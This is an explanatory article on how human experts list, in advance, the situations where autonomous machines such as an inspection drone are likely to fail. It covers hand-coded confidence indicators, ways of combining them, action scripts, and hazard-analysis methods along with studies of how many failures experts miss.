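# Expert-written limits for autonomous systems: listing in advance where a machine's capabilities fail

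## What does it mean for a machine to know its limits?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions to complete a task someone has given it. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, pilotless aircraft and software assistants that book trips. All of them sometimes fail, and the person in charge would like a warning beforehand. Human experts can provide one by listing, before the machine starts work, the situations where it is likely to fail. When one of those situations comes up, the machine alerts its supervisor or declines the task. Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed a version of this in 2015 under the name "machine self-confidence", and later researchers have tried to replace the experts' list with something the machine computes itself.

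Here, a machine can know a limit without awareness, as long as it has a record or an estimate that separates the tasks it can do from the tasks it cannot, and that information affects what it reports or does.

### Why supervisors misjudge machines

People are fairly good at judging each other's abilities. A manager who watches a new colleague handle one difficult customer can guess how the colleague will handle the next, and will have some idea of how they will handle paperwork. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2023 that this skill breaks down with AI programs, because a program's competence may be far narrower than any person's would be. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he later added that observers usually overestimate that competence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, add that most autonomous systems have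 no way to report that a job is too hard, whereas a person can usually tell a manager.

Brooks was reporting a practitioner's impression. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) quantified it. The researchers showed people how a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) had answered one question, then asked whether this changed their estimate of its chances on another. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. Larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because a short exchange had left people overconfident about the largest models.

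Vafa and colleagues use an example to explain how a better machine can do worse in use. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Another does all the arithmetic and also multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who has seen it handle multivariable calculus may well use it for all of mathematics, including the part it gets wrong, while the user of the first model uses it only for arithmetic and sees no errors. The models they tested, including GPT-4, are now old, but the example applies to any machine whose abilities stop where a person's would not.

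Experience corrects these misjudgments slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with a separate fixed accuracy for each job. Participants should have started afresh with each job, but those whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one job began the next 3 to 4 points higher. Within a job, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, prescribes.

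People also seem to pay more attention to how often a tool fails than to where. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error and 21 cents among those who had seen five. They did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on the simplest diagrams and people who saw them on the most complex, although the researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more. The stakes were tiny and the task artificial. Still, a supervisor deciding whether to hand over a particular job needs to know where the tool fails, not just how reliable it seems overall.

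Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See trace such cases partly to a mismatch between trust and capability: *overtrust* exceeds what the system can do, *distrust* falls short of it, and *calibrated* trust matches it. Misuse can also lead to disuse. According to *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a supervisor who misjudges a robot may accidentally push it beyond its abilities, and may then be so surprised by the failure that they avoid using the robot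 even for work it does well.

Israelsen and Ahmed (2019), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right*, advise that a warning system aim for appropriate behavior from people rather than appropriate trust. They cite an earlier experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust without a matching change in their behavior. Behavior, such as whether a supervisor sends the machine out, can also be observed and counted.

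### Competence and its boundary

*Competence* is a system's ability to do a given task, in given circumstances, to a standard someone has set. Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, use "proficiency" for much the same thing and break it into four parts: how likely the robot is to accomplish the task and to what extent, within what time, in what range of surroundings, and relative to what standards.

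Suppose an electricity company owns a drone that photographs pylons so that engineers can look for cracks and rust, and the drone's supervisor sits in an office many miles away. This arrangement is realistic. In *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) describe how human operators are generally moving from the cockpit to supervisory jobs, where the aircraft may be out of sight and they have to make decisions from complicated sensor data.

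The company counts a mission as a success if the drone brings back a usable photograph of every joint and lands with a fifth of its battery left. This is the *competency standard*, the level of performance that a person sets to divide success from failure. If the company later requires the photographs to show cracks as small as one millimeter instead of five, the drone becomes less competent even though it hasn't changed.

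A *situation* is one combination of task, surroundings and machine condition, for example a tall lattice pylon, a stiff crosswind and a two-year-old battery. The definition includes all three because a change in any one can turn success into failure. In *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich similarly tie proficiency to a goal, an environment and a system configuration. They call a machine proficient "at" a goal if it succeeds with one configuration in one environment, and proficient "within" a range if it succeeds at that goal across many. One good flight on a calm day shows only that the machine is proficient "at" its goal.

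The *failure region* is the set of situations in which the drone would fall short of the standard. The *competency boundary* separates those situations from the ones it can handle. No one can observe this boundary directly, but experts can write down a *listed region*, the set of situations they consider beyond the machine. If F is the failure region and L the listed region, a perfect list would have L = F. Real lists err in two ways. When a situation is in F but not in L, the drone accepts a mission and fails, which is a *missed failure*. A *needless refusal* occurs when the drone turns down a mission it would have completed, because the situation is in L but not in F.

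A sharp boundary is a simplification, since luck plays a part in most missions. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary delivery truck that has to keep its cargo of doughnuts away from a motorcycle gang. Conditions that its designers did not plan for may lower the truck's chances, but it might succeed anyway because the gang's motorcycles could break down. One can still draw a boundary by choosing a cut-off, for instance by defining the failure region as every situation where the drone would fail more than one time in twenty. Somebody has to choose that number too, and it becomes part of the standard.

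### What a list gains and what it costs

Suppose the company plans 10,000 missions, and the drone would fail on 400 of them if it flew them all. The experts' list covers 900 of the missions, including 300 of the 400 failures. These numbers are invented.

| | On the list, so declined | Not on the list, so accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone would fail | 300 | 100 (missed failures) | 400 |
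| Drone would succeed | 600 (needless refusals) | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The list prevents 300 of 400 failures, or 75%, and reduces the failure rate from 4% of all missions to about 1.1% of accepted missions (100 of 9,100). A list that picked 900 missions at random would include only 36 of the 400 failures on average, and the failure rate among accepted missions would stay at 4%, so the reduction comes from the experts' knowledge.

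Because of the list, the drone did not fly 600 inspections that it would have completed, two for every failure avoided. So the list is worth using only if a failed mission costs the company more than twice as much as a needless refusal. A failure probably does cost that much if the drone gets tangled in a live power line, but it may not if the result is a blurred photograph and a second trip.

Neither error count is very informative alone, because an empty list causes no needless refusals and a list that covers every situation misses no failures. The metrics that Norton and colleagues collect therefore include accuracy-versus-rejection curves, which plot a system's accuracy on the tasks it accepts against the share of tasks it turns down. On such a curve, the drone would go from 96% success with no refusals to 98.9% with 9% of tasks refused.

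The list may look worse to a supervisor than it is. It covers only 6.25% of the good missions (600 of 9,600), yet two out of three refusals are needless because good missions far outnumber bad ones. If the drone improved until only 1% of missions would fail, and the list still covered the same proportions of good and bad missions, almost nine in ten refusals would be needless. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often create them by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. A supervisor who has overruled the list several times without harm may stop reading it, and the 300 failures it had been preventing would then occur.

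The company will also notice missed failures much more easily than needless refusals. A missed failure leaves a damaged drone or a bad set of photographs, but after a needless refusal nobody flies the mission, so nobody learns that it would have gone well.

### Before, during and after a task

The drone's list is most useful before takeoff, when the supervisor can still send a human crew or wait for better weather. Researchers call assessment before a task *a priori*, assessment during it *in situ*, and assessment afterwards *post hoc*. According to Norton and colleagues, a priori assessment gives a prediction, in situ assessment lets the robot adapt or switch to a new goal, and post hoc assessment informs later behavior and learning.

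An answer that was right at takeoff can be wrong ten minutes later because the wind has risen or a motor has started to overheat. The drone could keep checking its list in flight if it has sensors for the listed conditions. Another approach is to watch for surprises. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) used a simulated delivery task to test an algorithm that decides when to reassess by running a quick statistical comparison of what the machine observes with what its own model predicted. For the drone, a battery draining twice as fast as predicted would be a reason to reassess, even if nobody had put weak batteries on the list.

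### Confidence is a report

*Machine self-confidence* is a system's reported estimate of its own ability to carry out an assigned task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) defines the bottom of the scale as meaning that some aspect of the task falls completely outside the system's competency boundary, and the top as meaning that every aspect lies well within it. The estimate may be wrong. For example, a drone with a cracked propeller and no sensor to detect the crack may report full confidence and crash.

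Engineers therefore need to check the drone's reports against results. If it reports a 90% chance of success on each of a hundred missions, about ninety of them should succeed. Israelsen and Ahmed cite the Kalman filter as a precedent. This standard method estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy sensors and computes a margin of error for each estimate. Engineers test that margin against simulations and real sensor data before they rely on it.

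A drone that reported a 96% chance of success before each of the 10,000 missions would be exactly right on average, but its reports would not help its supervisor choose which missions to cancel. The drone also has to report a lower chance for the missions that are going to fail. Lee and See draw the same distinction for human trust, using "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the automation can do.

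### Where the information comes from

A machine can get information about its limits in three ways. Experts can write it down, as when an engineer who has seen drones fail in high wind enters a maximum wind speed, and the drone declines any mission above it. The machine can calculate it, for instance by simulating the planned flight many times under today's forecast and counting how often the flight meets the standard. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework of this type, in which the machine derives its confidence from its own planning. Or the machine can learn it from experience, as when the drone's records show that photographs from coastal pylons are repeatedly blurred. In 2020, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues proposed a similar approach for robots and vehicles that sometimes need human help, in which the system keeps updating a model of its own autonomy as it works.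 Learning requires some failures, and calculation requires a model of the task that is good enough to simulate, while a written limit requires only a person who already knows what goes wrong.

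## How do experts write the limits into the machine?

Expert-written limits are the oldest of these methods. In a 2015 conference paper, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*, Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed that designers decide in advance how much confidence a system reports in different circumstances.

### The 2015 proposal

According to a later outline of the proposal by Israelsen and colleagues, designers use their expertise to hand-code a set of indicator values for each implementation of a system, and supervisors see those values in graphical form. The aim is to alert people during a task to gaps in what the machine can perceive and decide. A *hand-coded indicator* is therefore a confidence value that an expert assigns in advance to a kind of situation. During the task, the machine only has to recognize the situation and display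 the value.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, name the two parts of the design. The sensing-optimization/verification-action (SOVA) model captures the machine's self-confidence, and the Trust Annunciator Panel displays it to the operator. As its name suggests, SOVA covers the machine's work from taking in information, through choosing and checking a plan, to acting on it. In an aircraft cockpit, an annunciator panel is a block of small labeled lights, one for each system, that shows the pilot at a glance which system needs attention.

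Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, summarize the 2015 work a little differently. They write that Hutchins and her co-authors represented an unmanned vehicle's self-confidence by measuring the uncertainties in its sensors and planners. This is consistent with hand-coding if the vehicle automatically measures something, such as the quality of its position fix, and a designer has decided in advance how much confidence each level of quality deserves.

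These summaries don't specify how the separate indicators combine into a warning. A designer who adopts the approach has to divide the system into functions, name the conditions that degrade each function, and assign a value to each condition. The designer then has to choose a rule for combining the values, give the machine a way to detect the conditions, and decide what the supervisor will see.

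### From functions to values

Starting with the machine's functions helps because most conditions impair only one of them. Fog, for example, obscures a camera's view but doesn't affect the battery.

Cao and colleagues went through this process for a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit. They divided its software into a mapper, which turned pictures from an overhead camera into a map, a planner, which found a path on the map, and a controller, which drove the wheels. Then they wrote down what had to be true for each part to work. The mapper had seven conditions, including up-to-date images, a camera in the expected position, and no other objects in the robot's blue or the charger's red. The planner and controller had four each. For example, the planner required that nothing in the maze move except the robot, and the controller required wheels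 that carried the robot straight when it was meant to go straight. This simple job therefore had 15 conditions, not counting the requirement that each part receive correct output from the one before.

One of the mapper's conditions was that no obstacle be white, presumably because the mapper treated white as open floor. Someone watching the robot would be unlikely to think of this condition, which is a good reason to have the people who built the software write its limits.

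The table below applies the same procedure to the inspection drone, using invented entries. Its values follow a scale that Matthew Aitken proposed, as described by Israelsen and Ahmed. On this scale, −1 is a complete lack of confidence in achieving the mission's objectives, 0 is total uncertainty, and 1 is complete confidence.

| Function | Listed condition | How the drone detects it | Normal value | Value under the condition |
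|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Fewer than six satellites in view | Satellite receiver | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Wire detection | Low sun directly ahead | Clock, compass and position | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Route planning | Pylon type missing from the drone's library | Library search before takeoff | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Flight control | Wind above 10 meters per second | Drift from its satellite position | 0.9 | −0.8 |
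| Photography | Film of salt on the lens | It cannot | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The numbers in the last column are judgments. Israelsen and Ahmed write that such values ideally capture an expert designer's assessment of how reliable and suitable the system is for the task. Here the expert gives strong wind −0.8 because the drone can rarely hold still enough for a sharp photograph, and low sun only 0.2 because the drone can often approach the pylon from the other side.

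If an expert lowers a value because a failure would have serious consequences, the value no longer reflects only how likely the drone is to fail. A supervisor who then weighs the consequences of a crash against those of a delay would be counting the consequences of the crash twice.

The table also has only two values for wind. The value is 0.9 at 9.9 meters per second and −0.8 at 10.1, although the drone flies almost equally well at both speeds. Cao and colleagues allow a check to return either a yes-or-no answer or a number on a scale, so the drone's designer could lower the value gradually between, say, 6 and 12 meters per second. This would be more accurate, but the expert would have to justify a whole curve instead of one threshold and two values.

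### Combining the values

A supervisor deciding whether to approve a mission may want a single overall figure. That figure could be the lowest value or the average, and the two can give very different warnings. The next table shows both for the drone, again with invented numbers. Its verbal ratings come from Conlon and colleagues, who applied them to a calculated score on the same scale. Scores below −0.75 were "very bad", those from −0.75 up to −0.25 "bad", those up to 0.25 "fair", those up to 0.75 "good", and anything higher "very good".

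| Conditions present | Lowest value | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 (very good) | 0.90 (very good) |
| Low sun | 0.20 (fair) | 0.76 (very good) |
| Low sun, few satellites, unfamiliar pylon | 0.20 (fair) | 0.52 (good) |
| Strong wind | −0.80 (very bad) | 0.56 (good) |

In strong wind, the lowest value gives a clear warning, but the average is still "good" because four healthy functions offset the bad one. The average even rates the windy mission slightly above the one with three mild problems. This makes little sense for a drone, since excellent route planning can't steady a shaking camera. The problem also gets worse as the designer adds functions. With 20 instead of five, the same wind would leave an average of about 0.82, which is "very good".

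The lowest value therefore suits a task where every function has to work. However, it stays at 0.2 whether the drone faces one mild problem or three, and three are surely riskier.

Multiplication handles both cases if the experts give each function a probability of success instead of a score. If five functions each work 95% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 77%, and if one of the five drops to 40%, that chance drops to 33%. This calculation is correct only if the functions fail independently. Multiplying the scores in the drone's table would be meaningless, because −0.8 times −0.6 is 0.48, which would indicate fair confidence.

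Israelsen and colleagues face the same choice with indicators that a machine calculates. They suggest two simple options, a "worst case" summary or a plain report of every value. They also point out that one indicator can be trustworthy only when a second is high, even though the second doesn't depend on the first. For example, the drone works out the wind from its drift, so poor satellite reception makes its flight-control value less trustworthy, but strong wind doesn't affect how far the satellite count can be trusted. Neither the lowest value nor the average would reveal this problem by itself, but a designer could add a rule that caps the flight-control value at the positioning value.

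### Recognizing a listed condition

Suppose a film of salt covers the lens on a calm, clear day. The experts foresaw this problem and wrote it down, but the drone has no way to detect it. Every function therefore shows 0.9, both combining rules give "very good", and the drone comes back with blurred photographs.

Cao and colleagues listed the camera's position among the mapper's conditions, but their experiments included no check for it. Israelsen and colleagues make the general point that a machine can, at best, detect only what its designers built it to look for.

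In the invented example of 10,000 drone missions, the experts' list covered 900 missions, including 300 of the 400 that would fail. The calculation assumed that the drone always recognized a listed situation, which gave a failure rate of 1.1% among accepted missions. If the drone recognizes only four in five, equally often among missions that would succeed and missions that would fail, it declines 720 missions and avoids 240 failures. The other 160 failures, including 60 in listed situations, fall among 9,280 accepted missions, which raises the failure rate to 1.7%.

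The company can have someone wipe the lens before each flight, or have the drone photograph a test card at its base and measure how sharp the picture is, which would make a dirty lens detectable. Setting the photography value permanently to 0, for total uncertainty, would be simpler, but the lowest value could then never rise above 0. The panel would show "fair" at best on every mission, and supervisors would soon learn to ignore it.

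The zero is also ambiguous. Conlon and colleagues define "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding the user's expectations or falling short, while Aitken's zero stands for total uncertainty. A drone known to fail on half its flights and a drone with no information about its lens would both show zero, although the supervisor could resolve the second case by having someone check the lens. A separate light marked "not checked" would avoid the confusion.

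The timing of a check also limits what it can detect. Cao and colleagues note that checks made before a robot starts are mostly restricted to the inputs of its software, such as its sensors and surroundings. The drone can count satellites and search its pylon library on the ground, but it cannot measure its drift until it is in the air. To warn of wind before takeoff, it would need a weather forecast, which may be wrong.

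A single gust should not set off an alarm in flight. To handle noisy checks, Cao and colleagues blended each new reading with the running value, weighting the old value 30% and the new reading 70%. If the drone's wind check returns 1 for acceptable wind and 0 for too much, one gust would lower the running value from 1 to 0.3, and a calm reading after it would raise it to 0.79. Two windy readings in a row would lower it to 0.09. An alarm set at 0.2 would go off after the second windy reading but not after a single gust.

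Cao and colleagues also added more general checks, because some conditions are hard to test and designers easily miss others. These "progress checkers" measured the robot's average speed and how much of the distance to the charger it had covered. For the drone, an equivalent would be the number of sharp photographs per minute. A salty lens would lower this number within a minute or two, even if nobody had listed it. But the warning would come after the mission had started to go wrong, and it would not identify the cause.

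### Showing the result

The supervisor can use the overall score to decide whether to fly the drone, but needs the separate lights to decide what to do next. In strong wind, a score of "very bad" is enough reason to hold the drone back. If the flight control light is on, the supervisor can see that the problem is the wind, so it makes sense to try again tomorrow. If the route planning light is on instead, waiting will not help, because the pylon is missing from the drone's library and the supervisor needs to add it or send a crew.

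A machine can also report its confidence in words. In the study by Conlon and colleagues, the robots did this in a sentence, for example that the green robot had good confidence in navigating to the goal. This is easy to understand, but it doesn't give the reason for the score. A designer who hand-codes the values can add a reason to each one with almost no extra work, since the expert had to name the condition anyway.

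### Scripts and ontologies

Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, store what experts know in *action scripts* instead of a table of indicators. Each script describes something a robot can do as a series of steps with conditions attached. The researchers demonstrated the idea with a dancing script for a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

The script had seven steps, in which the robot raised and lowered its arms, looked left, right and forward, and raised and lowered its arms again. The *preconditions*, required before the action starts, were that the arms were down and the head was straight. An *operating condition*, required throughout, was that the robot was standing. The *postcondition*, required at the end, was that it had danced. The robot's software checks each set of conditions at the proper time and treats the action as failed if an operating condition stops holding.

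Each script also has a probability of success. When a person asked the Nao how likely it was to be able to dance, it answered 0.9, the number Frasca and colleagues had given it. After it had danced once, it answered 0.91667. Treating the original 0.9 as the success rate over five earlier attempts and adding one success would give the same result. If the software works this way, the expert's number is a starting point, and the results of a few dozen dances would largely replace it.

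If an action has no probability of success of its own, the software multiplies the probabilities of its steps. An untried action that is a single basic movement gets a default of 0.5. A new action made of seven untried movements would therefore get 0.5⁷, which is less than 1%. The robot would report that it was almost certain to fail, mainly because the action has so many steps, even though it had no evidence either way.

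Frasca and colleagues acknowledge two shortcomings. The robot needs a probability for every action involved, and these may not be available. The probabilities also ignore the surroundings, so picking up an object has the same probability on a clear table as on a cluttered one. A designer can partly fix the second problem by adding conditions. If the drone's script for photographing a crossarm includes "wind below 10 meters per second" as an operating condition, that condition serves the same purpose as an entry on the experts' list, and the probability only has to cover what can still go wrong in lighter wind.

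A script supports more detailed answers than a panel of lights. During the dance, a person told the Nao to pause and asked which step it was on, which had come before and which would come next, and it answered each time. Israelsen and colleagues add that such scripts let a robot reason about how long a task should take and where it could fail. A supervisor might learn from the drone that it can reach the pylon and photograph the lower joints but not the upper ones, so the company could send a crew for the upper joints only.

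Other researchers have used an *ontology*, a structured description of the things in some domain and the relations between them. An ontology for the drone might record that the main camera takes photographs, that it needs a clean lens, and that the navigation camera can also take photographs, at lower resolution. Israelsen and colleagues describe two such systems. In 2013, Infantino and colleagues built an ontology from a humanoid robot's documentation, and the robot could then answer questions about its internal processes and abilities. In 2021, Aguado and colleagues developed one for an underwater vehicle, which used it to diagnose its own faults and reconfigure itself so that it could work for long periods with little human help.

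The underwater vehicle does more than warn. With the ontology just described, a drone that detected a fault in its main camera could switch to the navigation camera and continue. Whether the mission then succeeded would depend on the competency standard, because the lower resolution might be enough to find five-millimeter cracks but not one-millimeter cracks. The ontology would therefore have to include the standard as well, or the drone might complete a flight that produced nothing useful.

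### Why write limits by hand?

A table of hand-coded indicators is cruder than scripts and ontologies, but people can read it. An engineer, a supervisor or a safety inspector can look at "wind above 10 meters per second" and object that the limit should be 8. They do not need to understand the drone's planning software to do so.

They can also check the table before the drone flies. Four of the drone's five conditions are detectable, which makes 16 combinations of present and absent. An engineer could simulate all 16 on a workbench and confirm that the right lights come on. This would show that the warnings work as written, but the engineer would still have to run flight tests or trust the expert on whether −0.8 is the right value for strong wind.

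The table also doesn't require a record of the drone's own failures. Cao and colleagues used past runs to learn how much each broken assumption slowed their robot, and they produced those runs by distorting its camera images and altering the speed and direction of its wheels. This is easy in a simulator, but few electricity companies would want to fly real drones into power lines to collect the same kind of data.

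Finally, hand-coded values such as a wind limit work with any kind of software, because they depend on the situation and not on how the software computes. Israelsen and colleagues say that the calculated indicators in their FaMSeC framework depend heavily on predictions of how the whole task will turn out. Such predictions are much harder to get from a machine that has learned its behavior by trial and error without a model of its surroundings.

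### The work it takes

The main objection is the amount of work. Israelsen and Ahmed observe that the 2015 approach requires experts to assign a confidence value in advance to every scenario the machine could encounter. The drone's table needs only a normal and a degraded value for each of its five conditions, but it relies on the combining rule to cover the 32 possible combinations of conditions being present or absent. Experts who did not trust the rule would have to judge all 32 themselves. With ten conditions at three levels each, they would have to judge 59,049.

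The rule fails when conditions interact. Cold weather weakens the drone's battery, and a headwind makes the flight longer. The drone may manage with either one but run short of power with both. An expert who rated each condition separately would give both mild values, and neither the lowest value nor the average would reflect the combined risk. Adding a row for cold and headwind together is a simple fix, but the expert has to think of the combination first.

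Experts also have to start again for each new job. Israelsen and colleagues criticize scripts and ontologies for needing dedicated software and task-specific knowledge that typically does not carry over or scale up to tasks with many complex uncertainties. The drone's table has a milder version of the same problem. If the company started using the drone to inspect wind turbines, the satellite limit might still apply, but the pylon library would be useless and somebody would have to reconsider every value for photography.

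Cao and colleagues concede that designers could have put the effort of building checks into a more capable robot. An engineer who spends a week working out how to detect salt on a lens might instead fit a wiper. The wiper removes the failure, while a warning only allows the supervisor to avoid it, so the wiper is plainly better if salt is the only problem. A table is more useful for conditions that the company cannot engineer away, such as wind. It can include only conditions that someone has thought of, so engineers use structured methods known as hazard analysis to help identify them.

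## How many failure situations do experts miss?

Hazard analysis gives experts a routine for finding failures, so their lists depend less on what they happen to think of. It cannot prove that a list is complete. Researchers have tested for omissions by hiding part of a list to see who notices, having two teams analyze the same process separately, and comparing finished lists with recorded failures. They found large gaps each time, although most of the evidence comes from cars and hospitals rather than autonomous machines.

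### How the search works

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), experts go through a system part by part, or a procedure step by step, and ask how each part or step could fail, why, and with what effect. For the inspection drone, they might start with the battery and note that it loses capacity in the cold, so the drone could land short of its base. *Advancing risk management in nuclear medicine diagnostic and therapy* calls this the bottom-up approach. In the top-down version, experts begin with a bad outcome and look for the functions that could contribute to it. If the outcome were a blurred photograph, they would soon consider the lens, and perhaps the film of salt on it.

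A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for their plants, starts from what the system is supposed to do. The team combines each intended action with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause them. If the drone is supposed to climb to 30 meters beside a pylon, "more" means that it climbs too high, and the team might identify a barometer that misreads the height when the weather changes as a possible cause.

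*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. It is based on an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), her insight was that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among components that each work as designed. The analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers, including people. For each command a controller can give, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or too late. For example, "return to base" is sensible when the drone's battery is low, but dangerous if the drone is between two power lines and flies home in a straight line.

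Someone who examines each part separately can easily miss a failure that disables several parts at once. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An analyst who considered the failure of one cooling system at a time would have counted on the other four.

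*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents STPA as a way to fill gaps that FMEA and HAZOP leave. It cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset. That is a good result for a modest effort, but this judgment was made in hindsight and doesn't show how many defects the engineers missed.

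### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice gaps by creating one in a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. This kind of diagram, called a *fault tree*, groups the things that could go wrong into branches. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

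Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table uses the average estimates from Slovic and colleagues. Its last column, calculated from those averages, shows how much of the missing share people moved to "other".

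| Who judged the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share of failures in those branches | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | Actual "other" | Part of the missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 39% | 47% | 14% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 53% | 61% | 23% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 38% | 44% | 22% | 41% |

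Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The last column suggests the mechanics did somewhat better than that. On the same shortened tree, they recovered 41% of the missing share and the students 16%, although the groups were small. Expertise seems to help, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of the missing share, which included the whole ignition system. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

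The students who saw no starting, ignition or mischief branch assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among students who saw the full tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. If supervisors react the same way to a drone's list of limits, a short list will make the drone look safer than a long one, even if the list is short only because the experts stopped early.

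The experiment has two limitations. The researchers compared one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. Participants also judged a list that somebody else had written, so the result is most relevant to people who review lists, such as the safety inspector who has to decide whether anything is missing from the drone's table.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. The first is availability: causes that are not on the page may be harder to bring to mind. The second is ambiguity: readers may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch that is still there, such as by counting a faulty starter connection as a battery problem. The third is credibility: readers may trust that the tree includes everything important. If availability is the problem, the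 inspector should write down some failures before looking at the experts' list. Clearer labels would help with ambiguity, and a warning that the list is only a draft would help with misplaced trust.

It may not help much to ask the experts how complete their list is, because experts can be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, who asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

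### Two teams, one hospital process

Another test is to give two teams the same job. Shebl (2010) did this in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, asking two teams of hospital staff at two sites in one English National Health Service trust to analyze how the wards used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The wrong dose of either drug can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing, so staff have to measure the amount in the blood. The 14 participants included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The same leader and facilitator ran both teams' meetings under the same rules and stayed out of the discussion.

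The teams described the process in much the same way. One divided it into 8 main steps and 23 smaller ones, and the other into 10 and 29. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this overlap as 17%, which is 17 out of the 100 entries on the two lists. Each team found only 34% of the failures the other found.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed, by a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked. Here, the first team's 50 failures correspond to the marked fish, and 17 of the second team's 50 failures were among them. If the second list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found 34% of them, which puts the total at about 147. Together the teams found 83 different failures, or 56% of that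 total, and would have missed about 64.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some failures are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Two teams may also describe the same failure in different words, which hides a match and makes the total too large. If the estimate is about right, and each further team also found 34% of all failures independently, three teams would find 71% and it would take eight to pass 95%. It would probably take more, because the remaining failures would be hard to think of.

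The teams' backgrounds may explain part of the difference. One included a laboratory manager and listed laboratory analysis as a separate step. The other had four pharmacists, including a specialist in infectious diseases, and included two pharmacy reviews in its description. A company that wants a good list for its drone should therefore include on its team someone who climbs pylons for a living, as well as the engineers who wrote the software.

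The time available also affects which failures experts list. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes groups that analyzed treatments with CyberKnife, a robotic radiotherapy machine. Because they had little time for discussion, they mostly listed common failures from routine practice, which supervisors are most likely to know about already.

### From a long list to a short one

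Experts may find a failure that is still left off the list people act on. In an FMEA, the team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and deals with the highest numbers first.

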